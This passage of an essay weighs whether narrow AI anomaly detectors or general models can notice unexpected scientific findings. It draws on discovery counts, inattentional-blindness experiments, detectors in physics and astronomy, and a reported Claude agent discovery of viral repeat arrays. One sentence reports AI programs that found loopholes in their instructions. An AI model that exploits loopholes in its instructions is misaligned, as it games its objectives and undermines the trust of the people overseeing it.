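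A broader count by the astronomer Ron Ekers covers major astronomical discoveries of the previous 60 years. Norris reports that 7 of the 17 were planned, which leaves 10, or 59%, unexpected. An earlier paper, *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (2014), gives the total as 18, which would raise the unexpected share to 61%. With so few cases, reclassifying two unexpected discoveries as planned would bring the 59% below half. Neither figure supports Norris's remark elsewhere about "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected".

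Astronomy may also be unusual, because astronomers can't experiment on stars and many of their discoveries have come from new instruments that could detect fainter objects or faster changes than earlier ones. A chemist testing one reaction has less opportunity to find a new kind of object.

Norris lists what he thinks was essential to Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars. She was observing the radio sky at a new time resolution, examined all the data by eye, and knew her instrument well enough to tell a signal from interference. She was also observant, open-minded and persistent, and she worked in a group used to making discoveries. None of this requires knowledge of a distant field, so the list fits Kuhn's account of expertise better than it fits the generality claim. But the list is mostly about noticing the signal and ruling out an artefact, and much less about how astronomers worked out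 what a pulsar was.

In medicine, the count depends on where a discovery begins and ends. Ross and colleagues cite a figure of up to 33% for drugs, from a 2012 paper by Hargrave-Thomas on anticancer medicines. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, a historical analysis, concludes that purely serendipitous drug discoveries are relatively rare. Most are mixed, and typically an unexpected observation, often in laboratory animals, prompts a deliberate clinical investigation. John Cade's work on lithium roughly fits this pattern. In such cases, the whole discovery counts as serendipitous unless the first observation and the clinical trials are counted separately, as one accident and one planned success.

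### Which figures bear on narrow AI

The figures can't be averaged, because they concern different parts of research and have different consequences for a narrow system.

| What researchers counted | Share | What a narrow system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Results that contradicted a prediction (Fugelsang and colleagues) | 53% | A precise prediction, and knowledge of how the experiment can fail |
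| Papers whose main result answered a new question (Nagaoka and colleagues) | 40–49% | A way to recognise a question outside its original task |
| Hubble discoveries that nobody had planned (Norris) | 50% | Freedom to depart from the original goals, and in some cases a way to recognise an anomaly |
| Anticancer drugs involving serendipity (Ross and colleagues) | Up to 33% | Depends on which part of the discovery was unexpected |

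The laboratory figure is among the highest, but it is the weakest evidence against relying on narrow AI. A narrow predictor that forecast each result could detect a mismatch as well as a scientist could, but in these laboratories it would have flagged half the results. The difficult part was deciding which anomalies came from a bad method and which were worth repeating. That takes detailed knowledge of the experiments, which specialists have and developers might build into a narrow tool.

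The survey figure is a more serious problem for narrow predictors. In over 40% of papers, the data seem to have answered a different question from the original one, and a predictor trained only on the original question has no obvious way to recognise this. This is good evidence against leaving a narrow predictor to do research alone. It is much weaker evidence for the generality claim, because the new question may have been in the same field as the old one, where an ordinary specialist would have recognised it.

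None of these counts separates the new questions that a specialist could recognise from those that needed knowledge of another field. If 45% of papers answer a new question, and a tenth of those questions lie outside the specialists' field, a detector working with those specialists would miss the new question in 4.5% of papers. If half of the questions lie outside the field, it would miss the new question in 22.5%.

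## Experiments on whether people notice what they are not looking for

Experimenters who plant an anomaly can count how many people miss it, whereas surveys and case histories leave out the misses. The participants all have the broad knowledge required under the generality claim. If many of them miss something they could easily have understood, broad knowledge is not enough to make people notice an anomaly.

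### Playing cards in the wrong colours

In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published the playing-card experiment that Kuhn later used as evidence. They showed 28 students one card at a time, first for 10 milliseconds and then for longer and longer, up to a full second. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise an altered one. Even with a full second, they got about one altered card in ten wrong.

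Nearly all the students confidently mistook an altered card for an ordinary one at some point, for example by calling a black three of hearts a three of spades. Some compromised and described a red spade as purple or brown. Students who had already recognised one altered card recognised the next more quickly.

A person has to know playing cards to find a black heart odd, but the same knowledge led Bruner and Postman's students to see the card they expected. Bruner and Postman did not test anyone who had never seen playing cards, so their results can't show which effect is stronger. Most of their exposures were also far shorter than a scientist's look at a culture plate.

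### Gorillas and tumours in lung scans

People also miss things that they have plenty of time to look at. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as failing to notice an unexpected but fully visible stimulus while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a ball game and count the passes. About half missed a person in a gorilla costume who walked through the middle of the game and beat their chest.

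What people miss depends partly on their attentional set, meaning the things a task has prepared them to treat as relevant. They are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like those things or belongs to the same category.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, in CT scans of the chest. Each scan is a stack of images showing thin slices of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through them. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location, so most of the misses were not due to failing to look there.

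Most radiologists overlooked the gorilla, but this may not matter much because they never have to diagnose one. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a real disease. They recruited 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, and asked them to mark every lung nodule at least 3 mm across in a series of scans. The final scan came from a patient who also had a breast tumour 9.1 cm wide and enlarged lymph nodes, which can be a sign that cancer has spread. Afterwards the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything else, and then asked about each condition by name.

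| Task | Missed the breast tumour | Missed the enlarged lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the lung nodules (50 radiologists) | 33 (66%) | 15 (30%) |
| Choose from a list of possible findings (30 other radiologists) | 1 (3%) | 3 (10%) |

Experience made no visible difference to whether the radiologists found the tumour. Those who found it had left medical school 12.8 years earlier on average, and those who missed it 12.1 years earlier. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others, and neither did the radiologists who found more nodules.

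The radiologists were looking for nodules inside the chest wall, where the lymph nodes were, but the tumour lay outside it. Williams and colleagues think more people missed the tumour than the lymph nodes for this reason, despite its size. An attentional set may therefore cover places as well as kinds of object.

The second group's results show that the tumour was visible and that radiologists could recognise it. But because the list they chose from included "a breast mass", the results don't show that a radiologist with a vaguer instruction, such as to report anything unusual, would have found it. The experiment also used only one scan with a tumour, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

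Still, this is strong evidence that knowledge isn't enough for the first step. These radiologists knew what a breast tumour looks like and why it matters, and one question was enough to make them use that knowledge. The situation is also common. According to a review that Williams and colleagues cite, about a quarter of diagnostic images contain a finding unrelated to the reason for the scan.

Few researchers have studied this directly, however. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review by Hults and colleagues, found only five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), which applies similar tests to AI, reports second-hand that 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity in an eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

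### When experts see less than beginners

Experts often do better than beginners at noticing the unexpected. Four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla in the lung scan, but none of the untrained people given the same task did. Experienced basketball players are also more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the ball game. One explanation is that experts find the main task easier and have attention left over.

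Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where expertise had the opposite effect. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched. In the sixth and last pair, one print contained the outline of a gorilla. Half of the participants saw a print with a small gorilla near the edge. For the others, the gorilla filled most of the print and was formed by thickened ridges, as if the finger had pressed harder there.

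- Nine of the 20 novices noticed the large gorilla, but only 2 of the 20 analysts did.
- Four of the 20 novices and 6 of the 20 analysts noticed the small one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The analysts missed the large gorilla more often than the novices did, even though they spent about twice as long on that pair (108 seconds against 55). They were also much better at the actual task, with 93% of their answers correct over the whole experiment against 69% for the novices. Pressure varies between prints of the same finger, so analysts learn to disregard it. Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed the gorilla because of this learned skill.

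The evidence for this is weaker than for the radiologists' blindness. The difference between the groups disappears if one counts only the people who mentioned the gorilla during the trial, and not those who described it when asked afterwards. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, and some research suggests that inattentional blindness increases with age. But age alone should also have made them worse at finding the small gorilla.

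If the explanation is right, it fits Kuhn's view that scientific training can suppress novelties. Learning a field includes learning which variations to ignore, so an expert will tend to miss a discovery that first appears as one of them. Broad knowledge would help only if something made the expert look at that variation again.

### A gorilla hidden in a dataset

When scientists look at data, a hypothesis might narrow their attention as an instruction to look for nodules does. Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested this on students in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They made up a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each person took on one day. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

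One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that women who took more steps had a lower body mass index, and say what else they could conclude from the data. The other group had no hypotheses and only had to say what they could conclude. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* gives the size of each group.

| Group | Students | Saw the gorilla | Missed it |
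|---|---|---|---|
| With three hypotheses | 19 | 5 (26%) | 14 (74%) |
| Without hypotheses | 14 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) |

Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio, based on odds of 9 to 5 for students without a hypothesis and 5 to 14 for students with one. The probability of seeing the gorilla was about 2.4 times as high for students without a hypothesis (64% against 26%).

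The published P value was 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about 3% of the time. The sample was so small that if one more student without hypotheses had missed the gorilla, the same calculation would have given 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bayesian Spectacles reanalysed the results and found them about six times more probable if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they have no effect. Someone who began by considering the two equally likely should then be about 86% confident that hypotheses hinder discovery.

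The two groups' instructions may have differed in another way. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post about giving the same data to AI models, reproduces them. In that version, the students with hypotheses had to choose a statistical test and calculate a P value, while the others read "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?" An instruction to examine the data invites people to plot it, so it could account for some of the difference between the groups' results. The post also gives the number of students as 164 and doesn't explain why the published analysis has 33.

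In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected to the idea of exploring data without a hypothesis. They argued that every observation depends on an expectation about what is worth measuring, and that even statistical tools contain assumptions about what matters. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, for example, because they had used a theory to work out what kind of instrument to build.

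They also thought the gorilla was a poor model of a discovery. It had nothing to do with health or exercise, so missing it was like a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. Everyone recognises a gorilla at once, but a plot of the raw data seldom shows why a scientific finding is important.

In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that the gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step with any data. The distraction was deliberate, because they wanted to know whether a hypothesis would distract students. They accepted that researchers need a lot of background theory, but said that only an idea they set out to test should count as a hypothesis.

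Their best example was a discovery by Susan Noble, the wife of one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. She and her colleagues had found an electric current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way. They called it the "funny" current because they doubted where it came from. The team knew what normal heart currents looked like, but had not set out to test whether a strange one existed.

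In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) still insisted that data mean nothing without an observer who has a problem to solve. But much of the dispute is about the word "hypothesis", because both sides agree that an observer without expectations would find nothing surprising. They disagree about whether testing one particular idea makes it harder to notice other things. On this question the experiment modestly supports Yanai and Lercher, and the objection that people always have some expectation does not weaken that support.

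### Responses to an anomaly that people have noticed

A hypothesis can also affect how people interpret a pattern they have seen. In a later experiment, described in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealthier people to be happier, then showed them all the same plot of invented data. In the plot, wealthier people were happier within each age group but less happy overall, because the older groups were both wealthier and less happy.

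When asked if the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, 42 of the 119 students who had expected a positive relationship said yes (35%), compared with 7 of the 52 who had expected a negative one (13%). The students chose their own expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some may also have said no because a correlation doesn't prove a cause. But the difference is large, and it fits the idea that people shown contradictory evidence accept the part that agrees with them.

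In 1993 the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict their theory. They drew on the history of science and on research with students.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | Fleming's colleagues glanced at his plate and forgot about it |
| Rejecting | No | No | Dunbar's biologists blamed a faulty method |
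| Excluding from the theory's scope | Possibly | No | An engineer decides that a strange signal is a question for astronomers |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | Penzias and Wilson lived with noise that they could not explain |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | No | Shanklin wondered whether a volcano had caused the low ozone readings |
| Changing the edges of the theory | Yes | In part | Farman kept the idea that CFCs destroy ozone but added the effect of extreme cold |
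| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Astronomers gave up the expectation that the universe's expansion was slowing |

The examples in the table are not Chinn and Brewer's. In all but the last two responses, the person sees the contrary data but leaves the theory unchanged. These responses aren't necessarily mistakes, since most odd results come from faulty methods and a scientist who changed theories after each one would make no progress. But a person or machine that reliably notices anomalies could still make few discoveries if it responded in these ways.

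### How far a gorilla resembles a scientific anomaly

These experiments make noticing look easier or harder than it is in research. A child could recognise the gorilla, but Yanai and Lercher concede that a researcher at the limits of what is known needs a deep understanding of a field even to see that a pattern is surprising. People who miss a gorilla would presumably miss many of these subtler anomalies too, and better attention would solve only part of the problem because they would also need that understanding.

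In another way the experiments are too hard, because they give people only one chance to notice something. Agre's unexplained protein kept turning up, and Shanklin had ozone readings from many Octobers. If an observer has a one in six chance of noticing something each time, like the radiologists with the gorilla, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten independent tries is 84%. Real chances are not independent, since somebody who has learned to disregard a variation will probably disregard it the next time, but a persistent anomaly must still be easier to catch than one that appears only once.

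The experiments also provide little information about false alarms. Someone who reported every smudge and coincidence would notice every gorilla, but would raise too many false alarms to be useful in a laboratory. Yanai and Lercher acknowledge that exploring data without a hypothesis produces many spurious patterns, but they did not count how many their students reported. A fair comparison between focused and open-minded observers would need to count both the real anomalies they noticed and the spurious ones they reported, as would a fair comparison between anomaly detectors.

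The breast tumour is a better example of a missed anomaly than a gorilla because it was real, important and within the radiologists' expertise. Their failure to see it does not refute the generality claim, which holds that a broad world model is necessary, not sufficient. But it weakens any expectation that a system will notice anomalies simply because it knows a lot.

It also gives the substitution claim some support. A program that marked unusual masses anywhere in a scan would not miss one because it was searching for lung nodules. A radiologist who saw the mark would very probably have known what the mass was, since 29 out of 30 recognised it when a list included the possibility. Marking the mass works for a tumour because medicine already has a name for it, but Penzias and Wilson gave their full attention to the noise in their antenna for a year and still did not know what it was.

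## Anomaly detection tools at work in physics, astronomy and the laboratory

Physicists and astronomers already run anomaly detectors on datasets too large for any group of people to look through. The results are the most direct test of the substitution claim, but only if it is clear who judged the flagged observations. If astronomers judged them, a success supports only the version of the claim that includes human specialists.

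### How a collider decides what to keep

At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS. A full record of one crossing takes up about a megabyte, so keeping them all would mean storing some 40 terabytes every second. Instead, a system called a trigger selects which crossings to keep. At CMS, custom electronics first take about four microseconds to accept or reject each crossing, and keep roughly 100,000 a second. Software then cuts these to a few thousand a second.

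Most trigger rules describe something physicists already want to study, such as an electron above a certain momentum. If a new kind of particle met none of the rules, the trigger would throw away every crossing that contained it, whereas NASA's ozone software kept the readings it flagged.

AXOL1TL, which CMS began using to collect data in 2024, is a trigger rule with no particular target. It is a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that gives each number in its compressed code a mean and a spread. Training pulls the means for common records towards zero. CMS trained it on crossings recorded without any selection, almost all of which contain only familiar processes. For each crossing, the network receives the momentum and direction of up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets (sprays of particles), along with any apparent missing momentum.

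The trigger has no time to rebuild the record and measure the error. AXOL1TL therefore runs only the encoder and adds up the squares of the means:

score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²

A crossing with means of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 would score 0.14, and one with means of 2, −1 and 3 would score 14. The calculation takes about 50 nanoseconds. Physicists set the cut-off according to how many extra crossings they can keep each second.

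The flagged crossings tend to contain unusually many particles or jets. Physicists look for an excess across many crossings rather than searching them one by one for a discovery, because familiar processes can occasionally produce almost any single crossing. An excess could be, for example, more pairs of jets than expected with a combined mass close to one value. CMS has not announced a new particle from the crossings that AXOL1TL selected.

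The detector's inputs also include no measurement of where a particle decayed, so it might miss one that travelled several centimetres before decaying into ordinary jets.

### Searches that found no new particles

Both experiments have also searched their recorded data for departures from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, without targeting a specific new particle.

| Search | Method |
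|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2018 | Compared data from 2015 with simulations in more than 700 classes of event and over 100,000 regions |
| CMS, 2020 | Made a similar comparison with data from 2016 |
| ATLAS, 2020 | Trained a classifier to tell events in one mass range from those in neighbouring ranges, since a new particle would make them differ |
| ATLAS, 2023 | Trained an autoencoder on the data, then looked for bumps in nine mass distributions among the events it rebuilt badly |
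| CMS, 2024 | Used several kinds of detector to look for pairs of jets with unusual internal structure |

None of the five found a significant departure. Either the detectors work badly or the data contain nothing for them to find, and a null result does little to show which. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the data contain a new particle, which a good detector would find half the time and a poor one 5% of the time. The good detector would then find nothing 97.5% of the time, and the poor one 99.75% of the time. Someone who had thought a detector equally likely to be good or poor would still be 49.4% confident, after a null result, that it was good. Conventional searches at the collider have not established any particle beyond the Standard Model either.

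Tests with planted signals provide better evidence. In 2018 ATLAS left known processes out of the predicted background to see whether its search would pick them up as if they were new. In 2024 CMS tested its anomaly detection methods on several kinds of simulated particle and found them considerably more sensitive to many of these than conventional methods. The tools can therefore detect some departures from what is expected, although physicists had already thought of all the signals they planted.

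The null results shouldn't count much against the tools, but they don't support the substitution claim either, because the tools have found no real anomaly for anyone to judge. If an excess did appear, hundreds of physicists would check it for artefacts and argue about its meaning.

### A hundred million Hubble images

AnomalyMatch, which David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez developed at the European Space Agency (ESA), has produced many more finds. Unlike an autoencoder, it learns partly from a person's opinion of what is interesting:

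1. An astronomer labels a small number of images as ordinary or anomalous.
2. A neural network learns from these labels and from a much larger set of unlabelled images.
3. The network scores the images and shows the astronomer those with the highest scores.
4. The astronomer corrects its mistakes, and the network trains again with the new labels.

O'Ryan and Gómez ran it on nearly 100 million small images cut from the Hubble Legacy Archive. The search took about two and a half days. At one second per image, a person would need about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years. The two astronomers then inspected the candidates themselves. According to ESA's January 2026 statement, they confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, of which more than 800, or about 60%, were not in the scientific literature.

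Most were merging or interacting galaxies. O'Ryan and Gómez's paper lists 417 new ones, 86 new candidate gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) and 18 jellyfish galaxies, which trail streams of gas. These are rare objects of known kinds, and any astronomer who studies galaxies would know why they matter. They had been in the archive for years because nobody had had time to look.

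This is good evidence that a detector and two specialists can do work that specialists alone could not. It is weaker evidence about recognising something new, since the network was trained on labels that reflected what astronomers already found interesting. The few dozen objects that O'Ryan and Gómez could not classify are closer to Merton's anomalous datum. The detector registered them, but nobody has yet said what they mean. The count of confirmed anomalies also doesn't show how many the network missed.

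### Odd radio circles

People were the first to notice odd radio circles. In 2019 the astronomer Anna Kapińska was looking through images from ASKAP, a radio telescope in Western Australia, and saw a faint ring that matched nothing she knew. She labelled it "WTF?". A few days later her colleague Emil Lenc found another. Ray Norris, who led the survey, had argued for years that astronomers would need software to find the unexpected in so much data.

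Faults in processing radio images often create rings, so the team first suspected an artefact. Observations with other telescopes showed that the rings were real, and another turned up in older data from a telescope in India. The team then compared the rings with known circular objects, such as the remains of exploded stars, and found no match. Ruling out these explanations required broad knowledge of astronomy, but no knowledge from outside it.

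In 2022 Nikhel Gupta and colleagues trained a self-organising map on ASKAP images. The method arranges a set of typical shapes on a grid and scores each image by how closely it resembles the best match. The astronomers looked at the 0.5% of sources that fitted worst and found two new candidate odd radio circles, whose appearance they already knew, and five other peculiar objects.

Unlike Kapińska, the map relied on other software to find sources first. Gupta and colleagues trained it on sources that this software had already catalogued as having several parts. If the software missed a faint ring, or recorded it as a single source, the ring would not be in the training set.

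In another case, the detector found the object first. Michelle Lochner and colleagues ran a program called Astronomaly on a survey by the South African telescope MeerKAT, and one of the sources it scored highly was a ring with a box-like pattern of bright patches. They named it SAURON and reported that no simple physical model easily explained it. An anomaly detector can therefore show specialists something their field does not yet understand. The researchers still did not know what the ring was, just as Penzias and Wilson did not know what caused the noise they had detected.

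These cases don't show whether people or detectors are better at finding new kinds of object, because nobody has given both the same fresh survey and counted what each missed. Early results from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile don't answer the question either. When the observatory released its first images in June 2025, it announced that software had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of observations. But the software searched for points of light that moved as an orbiting body would, so it was looking for a known kind of object.

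### SciLink and the scientific literature

In all these examples people judged what the flags meant. SciLink, a system for studying materials, gives part of that job to a general model. Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, describe how it works:

1. Narrow models extract measurements from the data, for example by locating each atom in a microscope image.
2. A large language model interprets these measurements and turns them into claims that somebody could test.
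3. A second agent searches the literature to find out whether anyone has reported each claim before.
4. A third agent scores the claim's novelty, from 1 for textbook knowledge to 5 for a finding that challenges established theory.
5. For claims that seem new, the system prepares a computer simulation, and it can also recommend the next measurement.

SciLink makes claims from everything it observes, including things unrelated to the experiment's purpose. It doesn't calculate how unusual an observation is, but relies on the literature search to remove what is already known. Including unrelated observations addresses the problem of the radiologists who missed a tumour because they were counting lung nodules.

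Yao and colleagues tried the system on three materials.

| Material | What SciLink claimed | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| A single layer of molybdenum disulfide | Missing sulphur atoms formed extended lines | 2 |
| A highly disordered sheet of reduced graphene oxide | High-current regions coincided with disordered areas containing oxygen groups or structural defects | 3 |
| A thin film of an organic semiconductor | The film had separated into tiny regions that emitted light differently | 2 |

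A score of 2 means somebody has already reported the finding, and 3 means similar but not identical work exists. Yao and colleagues present these as demonstrations and claim no discoveries. The system's own agent assigned the scores, and the researchers did not compare them with specialists' opinions. They say a real test would need a lot of new, unpublished data.

In the graphene example, a human expert told SciLink to consider how ripples in the sheet and a certain kind of electron scattering might contribute. SciLink then added the hypothesis that tiny wrinkles caused some of the variation, and its scoring agent gave this a 3 as well. SciLink worked out what to simulate after the expert had supplied the idea.

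Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents that analyse data sometimes overinterpret it, because they are told to find interesting features. The literature agent doesn't read figures, so it may treat a finding as new if earlier researchers showed it only in an image. Novelty is also a poor measure of significance, since a finding can be new but unimportant, such as the number of dust grains on a particular microscope slide.

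A search for earlier reports of the same observation could also miss its explanation. For the noise that Penzias and Wilson detected, such a search might have turned up Ohm's measurement but not Alpher and Herman's prediction.

### AutoDiscovery's search for surprises

AutoDiscovery, from Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, starts with a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data, and the system prompts the model many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. It treats the share of yes answers as the model's initial degree of belief. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, gives the model the result and repeats the prompts. If 27 of 30 answers were yes before the test and only 3 of 30 afterwards, the result was very surprising. AutoDiscovery uses the size of this change, measured as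 Bayesian surprise, to decide which lines of inquiry to pursue.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system in 2025 on 21 real datasets from fields including biology, economics and finance. With the same budget, it produced 5 to 29% more discoveries that the language model rated as surprising than competing search methods did. But the system was searching for exactly the results that the model would rate this way. In a more independent test, people trained in the relevant fields found about two-thirds of the discoveries surprising.

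That is encouraging, because it suggests that the model's expectations are similar enough to an expert's for its surprise to be useful. But a false result can also be surprising. Coding mistakes and misleading correlations would readily produce such results, so the second step of recognition matters at least as much here as in a laboratory. The experts' surprise also doesn't show that a finding has consequences for their field. AutoDiscovery can only test hypotheses about variables in the dataset, although the language model may draw on outside knowledge to propose them.

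### Systems that surprised their makers

Many reports of AI discoveries concern something unexpected that the system itself did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such cases involving the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves. The cases include programs that found loopholes in their instructions and others that produced new ideas.

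The best-known example is a move by AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played what is called a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that Go players were so shocked that they thought the move might be an artefact, caused by the operator's mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game.

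AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, which was a measure of how odd the move was. It chose the move because it predicted a good result. People then worked out what the move meant for their understanding of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

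Both programs were extremely narrow, so producing something new and valuable does not require broad knowledge. But the rules of Go define winning, so a program can learn the value of a strange move by playing on, while a chemist with a strange reading has no such score. Dharna and colleagues also mention algorithms that proposed quantum optics experiments. Researchers at first dismissed these experiments as impossible and later validated them, so there too people decided whether the surprising output was a mistake.

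Like the famous case histories, these are a biased sample, so they can't show how often machines recognise anomalies.

### The repeats that a Claude agent noticed

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a discovery in which, by its account, a general model noticed the anomaly. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says its Claude models found the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

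Anthropic asked Claude to search a public database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech account of the technical report, Anthropic suggested looking for unknown partner genes beside the enzymes but did not mention repeated DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

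A supervising agent asked another agent to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. It called the stretch "spectacular" because it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", possibly like the one in CRISPR. It counted the repeats and measured the gaps between them. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that it also searched the scientific literature.

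Anthropic named the system ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 regularly spaced repeats. In CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, a similar array produces short RNAs that guide an enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA. The ART array also produces short RNAs. In earlier measurements of one virus, they made up as much as 8% of the RNA copied from its DNA 15 minutes after infection.

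SMARTmania explains that ART only partly resembles CRISPR. The gaps between ART's repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, against about 30 in CRISPR, and ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active. Nobody knows what ART does, so its significance is still a guess based on its resemblance to CRISPR.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts its results by features chosen in advance. It misses anomalies in other features, so an expert still has to look over the results at the end of such surveys. Anomaly detectors have the same limit, and Claude's discovery of the repeat arrays is a fair example of overcoming it. Yoon and colleagues also traced the recognition of the arrays to signals inside the model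 that respond to repeated DNA.

But when the team repeated the whole search ten times, the agents missed the array in every run because they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes. They did come across the same group of enzymes almost every time. The most capable models recognised the repeats at least 90% of the time when the researchers gave them the sequence directly.

After ten failures in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The original run is a poor guide to the rate, because Anthropic would have had nothing to announce if it had failed. The models had the knowledge they needed but usually didn't look, much like the radiologists who missed the breast tumour.

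### The Copenhagen group's account

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. He first found them in 2022, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays a New York Times report. His group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own.

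Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and papers to Claude and worried that Anthropic had used them in training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

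Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his research and says he can't prove that it did, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thinks the search more likely depended on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Outsiders can't yet compare the results, because his are unpublished.

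The ten repeated searches are some evidence that Claude did not remember the array from his drafts. A model that had learned about the array would have had a reason to look at the DNA in front of the genes, but no agent did in those ten runs. This is far from conclusive, since models often fail to use what they have learned.

The session transcripts that Yoon and colleagues describe suggest that the model, rather than a person at Anthropic, noticed the repeats. Yoon and colleagues all work for Anthropic, and no outside group has confirmed their account, but they also reported the ten failures, which did not help their case. Mestre's group may well have noticed the repeats before the model did. Other researchers had also come close. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 article in the Journal of Virology had described such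 an enzyme in one virus and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

People did more than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic's scientists chose a family of enzymes that had already led to useful tools, directed attention to the neighbouring genes, and carried out the laboratory experiments. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He also pointed out, according to Recul, that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. His description fits the search as a whole, but it fits the moment of recognition less well, because nobody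 had told the agents to look for repeats.

A narrower model had already helped researchers make a similar find. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT, which specialises in CRISPR, had collected a set of proteins too varied to compare by standard methods. The team grouped them with a protein language model, a network that learns from protein sequences. One group stood apart from the rest. According to the McGovern Institute, it interested the researchers because the proteins' genes contained regularly spaced repeats like those in CRISPR. They named these systems TIGR-Tas and found more than 20,000 different proteins of this type.

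In that case the narrow model separated the unusual group, and CRISPR specialists saw why the repeats mattered. Under the substitution claim, detectors and human specialists would divide the work in this way. Because Zhang's team found its repeats like this, the discovery of ART doesn't show that finding such an array requires a general model. In Anthropic's search, though, the general model did the specialists' work of recognising the pattern and connecting it with CRISPR.

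## Experiments with narrowly trained predictors

The argument that narrow AI can't replace general AI in research depends on narrow predictors having no broad world model. But an accurate predictor might have learned one, since knowing how something works is a good way to predict it. Researchers have tested this by training networks on data whose underlying rules they know. Others have found ways to get anomalies out of a predictor whether or not it has a world model.

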